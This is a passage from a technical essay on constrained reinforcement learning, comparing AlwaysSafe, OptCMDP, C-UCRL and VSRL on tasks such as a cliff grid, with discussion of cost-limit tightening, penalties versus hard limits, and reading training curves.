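A limit can be both binding and aligned, as it is on the cliff grid.

With a loose limit, the waiting time depends on how far the best policy's cost is below the limit. In the two-step example, the highest-reward policy has a cost of 0.9. With the narrow margins used in the experiments, it passes the plain test after 71 visits for each first action if the limit is 0.95, after 318 if it is 0.92, and after 1,091 if it is 0.91. Halving the distance to the limit roughly quadruples the data needed. At a limit of exactly 0.9, the policy is still safe but never passes.

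### The three AlwaysSafe experiments

Simão and colleagues tested AlwaysSafe only on tasks with binding limits: the two-step example, the cliff grid and a cycle of three states. At each step in the cycle, the agent can stay, with no cost or reward, or move to the next state at a cost of 1. Moving earns a reward of 1 from the first state, 2 from the second and 3 from the third. The figures for this task assume the agent starts in the first state.

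| | Three-state task | Two-step example | Cliff grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per episode | 6 | 2 | 15 |
| Training episodes | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Cost limit | 3 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Best return without a limit | 12 | 1 | −7 |
| Cost of that policy | 6 | 0.9 | 8 |
| Best safe return | 6 | 0.2 | −10 |
| Return lost per unit cut from the limit | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last row shows how much the best safe return falls for each unit the safety limit is lowered. On the cliff grid, for example, lowering the limit from 2 to 1 would reduce the best safe return from −10 to −10.5.

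Simão and colleagues ran each agent 100 times on each task and averaged the results:

| Agent | Three-state task | Two-step example | Cliff grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | broke the limit | broke the limit | broke the limit for hundreds of episodes |
| Greedy policy without a test | safe, best return | broke the limit | not run |
| Conservative policy only | safe, lower return | safe, lower return | safe, best return |
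| Plain test | safe, no switch | safe, no switch | not run |
| Plain test, planning for 0.9ĉ | safe, lower return | safe, switched after about 500 episodes | not run |
| Tightening | safe, best return | safe, best return | not run |

In the thesis, Simão added an agent that plans with the most likely costs and transition probabilities and is optimistic only about rewards. It also broke the limit in all three tasks. So OptCMDP's optimism about costs can't be the only cause of violations, and an agent has to err on the side of caution to stay safe.

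### A puzzle in the three-state task

The conservative policy should have done better in the three-state task. An agent that moves in the first three steps and then stays earns 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 at a cost of 3, which is the best safe return. A conservative policy could do this because it requires knowing the time step but not the state. However, Simão and colleagues write that the optimal policy cannot be computed in the abstract state space. They adapted the task from *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng and Ratliff, 2020), where the agent runs forever and its policy cannot depend on time, so it could not move three times and then stay.

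The cause is probably how AlwaysSafe obtains the conservative policy. The linear program solves for the best greedy policy, and several are equally good. For instance, the agent could toss a coin at the start and again after every three steps. On heads it makes a full round of three moves, and on tails it waits. This also earns 6 on average at an average cost of 3.

The greedy policy can finish a round it has begun because its action depends on the exact state. Averaging over the merged states gives a conservative policy that moves with probability one half at every step. This policy has the same cost, but it often makes the low-reward first move and then runs out of time before the high-reward third one. Its expected return is 5.34.

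Two results fit this account. According to Simão's thesis, the conservative policy lost about 210 units of reward over 300 episodes, or 0.70 per episode, which puts its return at 5.3. The plain test also never approved the greedy policy. A policy that moves in the first three steps regardless of the state has a cost of 3 in every possible model, so it would have passed without any data. The solver's plan must therefore have depended on the state. Optimism may have led to this choice, because when the transition estimates are slightly uncertain, an optimistic planner can assume that waiting in the first state will sometimes lead to the second at no cost.

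The shortfall is therefore weak evidence that merging states reduces reward in this task. It is also unclear from the return of the agent that planned for 0.9ĉ whether it switched. Its planned cost was at most 2.7, and a policy with that cost can earn a return of at most 5.4 here, which is hard to distinguish on a graph from the conservative policy's 5.3.

### Why the limit helped on the cliff grid

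AlwaysSafe stayed safe on the cliff grid and lost less reward than OptCMDP, even though the safety limit is binding there. The shortest route takes seven moves along the edge, and keeping to the limit adds an average of three moves per episode. A single fall reduces reward by 100, about as much as the extra moves do over 33 episodes. An agent that avoids the edge for safety will fall less often while it learns, and this can outweigh the longer route.

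But AlwaysSafe also had the true transition probabilities, and the limit alone doesn't rule out falls, because an agent can step off the cliff directly from the starting cell without incurring any safety cost. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to give both agents the same transition probabilities and impose the limit on only one.

Simão found a similar advantage in the taxi task. An agent that used the safety model but ran its greedy policy untested learned sooner than the agents without a safety model both to avoid running out of fuel and to earn high rewards. A taxi without fuel can't deliver anyone, so reward and safety don't conflict in this task. Again, this agent knew the fuel consumption from the beginning, unlike the agents it was compared with.

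*Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) surveys methods that correct an agent's actions while it runs, and notes that several papers report better performance when safety and the task are aligned. An early example is *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt and colleagues, 2020). In its system, VSRL, an object detector locates dangerous objects in camera images, and a monitor checks each proposed action against rules that a theorem prover has verified. If an action is unsafe, the system replaces it with a random safe one. The proof assumes that the detector's error stays within a known bound, that the motion model is correct and that at least one safe action is always available.

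Hunt and colleagues compared VSRL with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning algorithm without safety rules:

| Task | Return with PPO | Unsafe actions in training | Return with VSRL | Unsafe actions in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect crosses and avoid circles | 10.5 | 7,500 | 10.5 | 0 |
| Follow another car at a fixed distance | 529 | 13,983 | 967 | 0 |
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 0.233 | 3,733 | 0.228 | 0 |
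| Clean up among obstacles | −0.25 | 3,819 | −0.225 | 0 |

In the car task, reward and safety clearly align, because a follower that crashes or falls behind also earns little. Hunt and colleagues designed the cleaning task so that the two conflict. Hitting an obstacle removes it and scatters new mess, so an agent could in principle earn more reward by hitting obstacles and cleaning up afterward.

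In practice, PPO did not learn to exploit the conflict. Both agents struggled with the cleaning task, and their returns were almost equal. The result shows that the monitor works when the reward encourages unsafe behaviour, but not how much reward an agent would lose by staying safe once it had learned to exploit the conflict. The large gain in the car task is ambiguous in the same way as the cliff grid result, because VSRL also started with a verified model of how the cars move.

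### The price of tightening

If a limit is binding, the agent has to stay a little below it until it knows the environment exactly. In the two-step example, the best tightened policy plays a in s10 with probability ĉ/(p + e), where e is the margin around a correct estimate of p. It therefore earns pĉ/(p + e) from action a, and the best safe policy earns ĉ. The difference is

return lost = ĉ · e/(p + e).

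With a margin of 0.05, the agent loses 0.005 per episode, or about 2.6% of the best safe return. With a margin of 0.01, it loses 0.001. The loss can't exceed 0.01 even at the start of training, because the upper end of the interval can't exceed 1. The conservative policy loses 0.02 per episode no matter how much data the agent has.

With the experimental margins, these losses add up to about 10 over 10,000 episodes. Simão measured 12.5 with the best settings. Much of the remaining difference may arise because the agent recalculates its policy only after a count has doubled, so it often works with wider margins than its data require.

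Zheng and Ratliff prove a more general bound on the price of caution. Their algorithm, C-UCRL, plans with costs at the top of their margins. As in the proof for OptPess-LP, mixing just enough of a cautious policy into the best safe one keeps the agent within the limit under these raised costs. The return lost to raised costs is then at most

2 × (extra return of the best policy / its extra cost) × the sum of the margins.

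The ratio in the brackets is the exchange rate again. It is 1 in the two-step example, where the best safe policy earns 0.1 more return and incurs 0.1 more cost than always playing b. It is 2 in the three-state task and 0.5 on the cliff grid. The factor of 2 and the sum over all states and actions make the bound loose, but the exchange rate alone is a useful guide. If the rate stays constant, as it does in these three tasks, multiplying it by the part of the limit that a designer holds back gives the return lost. Permanently planning for 0.9ĉ would lower the return per episode by 0.01 in the two-step example, 0.6 in the three-state task and 0.1 on the cliff grid.

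### A limit or a penalty

Instead of setting a limit, a designer can subtract a penalty of λ times the cost from the reward and let the agent maximise the result. Any ordinary learning algorithm can do this, and the problem always has a solution. If the costs are actual expenses, such as electricity or worn parts, a penalty is the better choice because it makes the agent weigh each unit of cost against the reward it brings.

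A fixed penalty is a poor way to keep the cost under a limit. In the two-step example, with a penalty of λ, playing a in s10 is worth 1 − λ and playing b is worth 0. If λ is below 1, the agent always plays a and incurs nine times the permitted cost, while if λ is above 1, it always plays b and earns half of what it safely could. If λ is exactly 1, the agent is indifferent, so it has no reason to play a one time in nine, which is the most the limit allows.

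| Task | Tipping point for λ | Cost below it | Cost above it | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step example | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Three-state task | 2 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Cliff grid | 0.5 | 8 | 0 | 2 |

Depending on the penalty, the agent on the cliff grid either walks along the edge or takes the long way round every time. No penalty makes it prefer the route in between. Zheng and Ratliff saw the same failure in their experiments, where an agent that maximised a weighted sum of reward and cost didn't reach the optimal policy, but their algorithm with a hard limit on cost did. Their simplest task has one state and two actions, and the higher-reward action costs more than the limit allows. The best safe policy takes that action 75% of the time. Their agent started from an even split and never went above 75% on average, whereas a weighted sum would favour the same action every time.

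Lagrangian methods adjust λ during training, but this controls only the average cost. A penalty also has to change with the task. If the designer multiplies every reward by ten, the tipping point also rises tenfold, but a limit of 0.1 doesn't need to change. Hunt and colleagues call the choice of penalty brittle because a penalty that is too small may not deter the agent from taking an unsafe shortcut to the reward.

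Könighofer and colleagues make a related distinction between restricting the agent's actions and building the safety requirement into its reward. An agent with a safety-based reward tends to behave safely after training, but it still needs some limits on its exploration to stay safe during training.

A hard limit has a weakness too, because it gives the agent no reason to reduce a cost that is already below ĉ. On the cliff grid, the best safe policy incurs the full cost allowed to save an average of one move per episode. If action a in the two-step example earned a thousandth of its present reward, the agent would still incur cost up to the limit to get it. A designer who cares about costs below the limit can keep ĉ unchanged and also subtract a small cost penalty from the reward. This doesn't affect AlwaysSafe's safety guarantee, because the proof doesn't involve the rewards.

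### Can strict safety lock in a poor policy?

An agent that must stay safe may gather too little data to switch to the greedy policy, as in the corridor with ten doors. Its total lost reward then grows with every episode. Even in the two-step example, the agent with the plain test lost 100 in total reward over 5,000 episodes.

Tightening reached the best safe return under the same limit, so strict safety wasn't the cause in that case. Tightening also worked in the cost chain, which Simão built to be hard to explore.

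Zheng and Ratliff guard against the problem by scheduling exploration. Their algorithm starts every episode with a fixed number of steps under a safe baseline policy, then runs the learned policy for a period that grows with each episode. After 100 episodes, the baseline has taken only about 2% of all steps but has kept collecting data everywhere. The proof requires a baseline that takes every action in every state with some positive probability, which few safe controllers in factories or cars would do. Such a baseline is harmless if the worst action only wastes a move, but on the cliff grid it would occasionally step off the edge.

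With a complete safety model, lock-in need not occur. Hunt and colleagues prove that a learning algorithm that finds the best policy without their monitor will find the best safe policy with the monitor. The monitor blocks only unsafe actions, and it can identify them without first collecting data.

The objection still applies where an agent could discover a better policy only by first running an unsafe one. The designer can try to get the missing data another way, for example from a simulator or a supervised trial with a higher limit. Otherwise the agent loses the extra reward because of the limit, and the designer should compare that loss with the harm the limit prevents.

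### Reading the training curves

The operator of a real machine sees only the cost and return of individual episodes, not the averages that Simão and colleagues plotted from simulations. It therefore helps to log three more things whenever the agent recalculates its policy: which policy it chose, the worst-case cost of the greedy policy, and the planner's predicted return.

A switch that never happens is easy to overlook. In the two-step example, the cost stays level at 0.1, which is also the cost of the best safe policy, and the return stays level at 0.18. Unless the operator knows that 0.2 is possible, the agent will seem to have finished learning. The operator can detect the problem from the predicted return for a plan with the full limit, which falls towards 0.2 as the data accumulate and never meets the actual return. The two would meet if the agent were running the policy it had planned.

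The worst-case cost helps to find the reason. In the two-step example, it exceeds the limit by 0.012 when the margin is 0.05 and by 0.002 when the margin is 0.01. An excess that keeps shrinking like this without disappearing is typical of a binding limit, and the remedy is tightening. If the excess stops shrinking while it's still large, the agent is probably not visiting the states that matter. Waiting won't help then, but tightening or better exploration may.

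A successful switch can lower the cost. When the agent that plans for 0.9ĉ switches in the two-step example, its cost drops from 0.1 to 0.095 while its return rises. Individual runs show this sudden change more clearly than an average over many runs, which turns it into a gentle slope because each run switches at a different time. If both cost and return start far below their later levels, the agent has probably tightened the limit too much.

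A return above that of the best safe policy is a sign of violations. Simão and colleagues count such an episode as having zero lost reward, so a curve of lost reward can look perfect while the agent breaks the limit. Their extended abstract on AlwaysSafe plots lost reward and violation side by side for the cliff grid, so readers can see when this happens.

When the cost itself is too high, the timing points to the broken assumption:

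| Pattern in the cost | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Over the limit while the conservative policy runs | Wrong safety model, or episodes that start differently than assumed | Costs and transitions in each merged ground state; starting states |
| Over the limit only after a switch | Confidence set without the true model | Width of the margins; transitions that the designer ruled out |
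| A jump or slow drift under an unchanged policy | A change in the environment or in the starting states | Recent data against older data |

A cost well above the limit shows up fairly quickly. In the two-step example, a true cost of 0.15 would be two standard errors above the permitted 0.1 after about 200 episodes. If that happens while the conservative policy is running, the operator should stop training, because the agent has no safer policy to fall back on.
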